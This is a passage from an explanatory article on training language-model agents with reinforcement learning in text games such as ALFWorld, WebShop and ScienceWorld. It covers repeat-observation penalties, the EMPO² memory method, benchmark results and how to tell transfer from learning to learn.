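To solve this, they subtract a small amount from the reward whenever an observation has already appeared in the same episode. An agent that takes 30 steps and sees only 12 different observations receives the penalty 18 times. This suits ALFWorld because every failed action there gets the same reply, "Nothing happens". The penalty therefore applies to every failure after the first, whichever action caused it, so the model learns to check whether an action is possible instead of just avoiding one particular command.

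Dupty and colleagues report higher success rates in ALFWorld and WebShop, with fewer invalid and repeated actions. A penalty is safer than a reward for novelty, because an agent can't earn points by wandering. But an agent that has to return to the countertop may see the same description again and be penalized for a necessary step.

EMPO², a method from Liu and colleagues, combines a reward for novelty with written memory. After each episode, the model writes a short tip, for instance that it searched the kitchen and bathroom without finding a green bulb. In some later attempts, the harness puts up to ten relevant tips in the prompt. The model also earns a bonus of 1/n for reaching a new kind of situation, where n is the number of similar situations seen before.

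Unusually, in some updates the training software takes successful attempts that used tips, removes the tips from the prompt, and makes the same actions more probable without them. This moves the solutions that the model found with the help of tips into its weights.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. ScienceWorld scores run from −100 to 100, and the models were tested on versions of the tasks that did not occur in training. EMPO² had no memory during these tests.

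| Method | ScienceWorld, average score | WebShop, success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −61.3 | 7.8% |
| Reflexion | 17.1 | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 66.1% |
| GiGPO (better version) | – | 75.2% |
| EMPO² | 75.9 | 76.9% |

In ScienceWorld, where a model has to search for what it needs, EMPO² more than doubled GRPO's score. In a circuit-building task like the one with the red bulb, the score rose from 15 to 94. In WebShop, its lead over GiGPO is well within the margin of error. These results suggest that EMPO² helps mainly where exploration is the obstacle. It is less clear which part of the method produces the gains, though on two ScienceWorld tasks, leaving out either kind of update that uses tips made the results worse.

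### Learning one environment, or learning how to learn

What a model learns from training depends on what stays the same across training episodes. Take the kitchen where the microwave works only after the player unplugs the toaster. If this rule holds in every episode, the model can learn to unplug the toaster and score well without paying attention to failure messages. If the rule changes at random between episodes, no fixed habit will work, and the model can earn a high reward only by trying something, noticing the result and adjusting.

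The effect of fine-tuning also depends on whether the training adds up reward within one episode or across several. Suppose an experiment loses 10 points now but has a 50% chance of revealing a recipe worth 15 extra points in every later episode. Training that scores each episode separately will discourage the experiment because of the 10-point loss. If the training instead adds up reward over five episodes, it will encourage the experiment, because the recipe could be used in the four later episodes and the expected result is −10 + 0.5 × 4 × 15 = +20 points.

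To find out which kind of learning took place, researchers can freeze the trained model and let it play several episodes in an unfamiliar environment. A higher score in the first episode means some of its old knowledge carried over, but only faster improvement over the following episodes means it has become a better learner.

Most of the results above concern a model's first attempt at a task. Tan and colleagues' model did laundry well without any practice, so its skills transferred, but this doesn't show that it would learn quickly from a surprise. GLAM's trouble with synonyms shows how narrow such skills can be. In an even clearer example, Dilkes and colleagues changed the rules of Snake so that eating an apple lost the player a point instead of earning one, and stated this in the prompt. Their best Snake player kept eating the apples and did considerably worse than the untrained model.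 Training had strengthened its habit of eating apples so much that a plain instruction no longer overrode it.

The bandit experiments come closer to teaching a model how to learn. The best button differs from game to game, so a model can't do well by remembering a color. Lower regret after training therefore means the model learned more from the rewards within each game. But Schmied and colleagues tested this on the same kind of game used in training, and *When Greedy Wins* found that trained models abandoned the best option more often even though their regret fell.

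Liu and colleagues ran a small test of how well models adapt to a new task. They trained models on one ScienceWorld task and then gave them another, such as a task about the lifespans of animals followed by one about which materials conduct electricity. During the second task, the weights stayed fixed, and the models could only write tips and read them in later attempts. Across three such pairs, the EMPO² models improved their scores by an average of 136% within ten rounds.

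Models trained with GRPO got the same kind of memory, but their results varied much more, and in some cases they scored below the model that had received no training. These findings cover only three pairs of tasks from one game, and Liu and colleagues call them preliminary. The findings still suggest that practice using a memory during training helps a model use one later, and that training without such practice can make a model worse at adapting to a new task.
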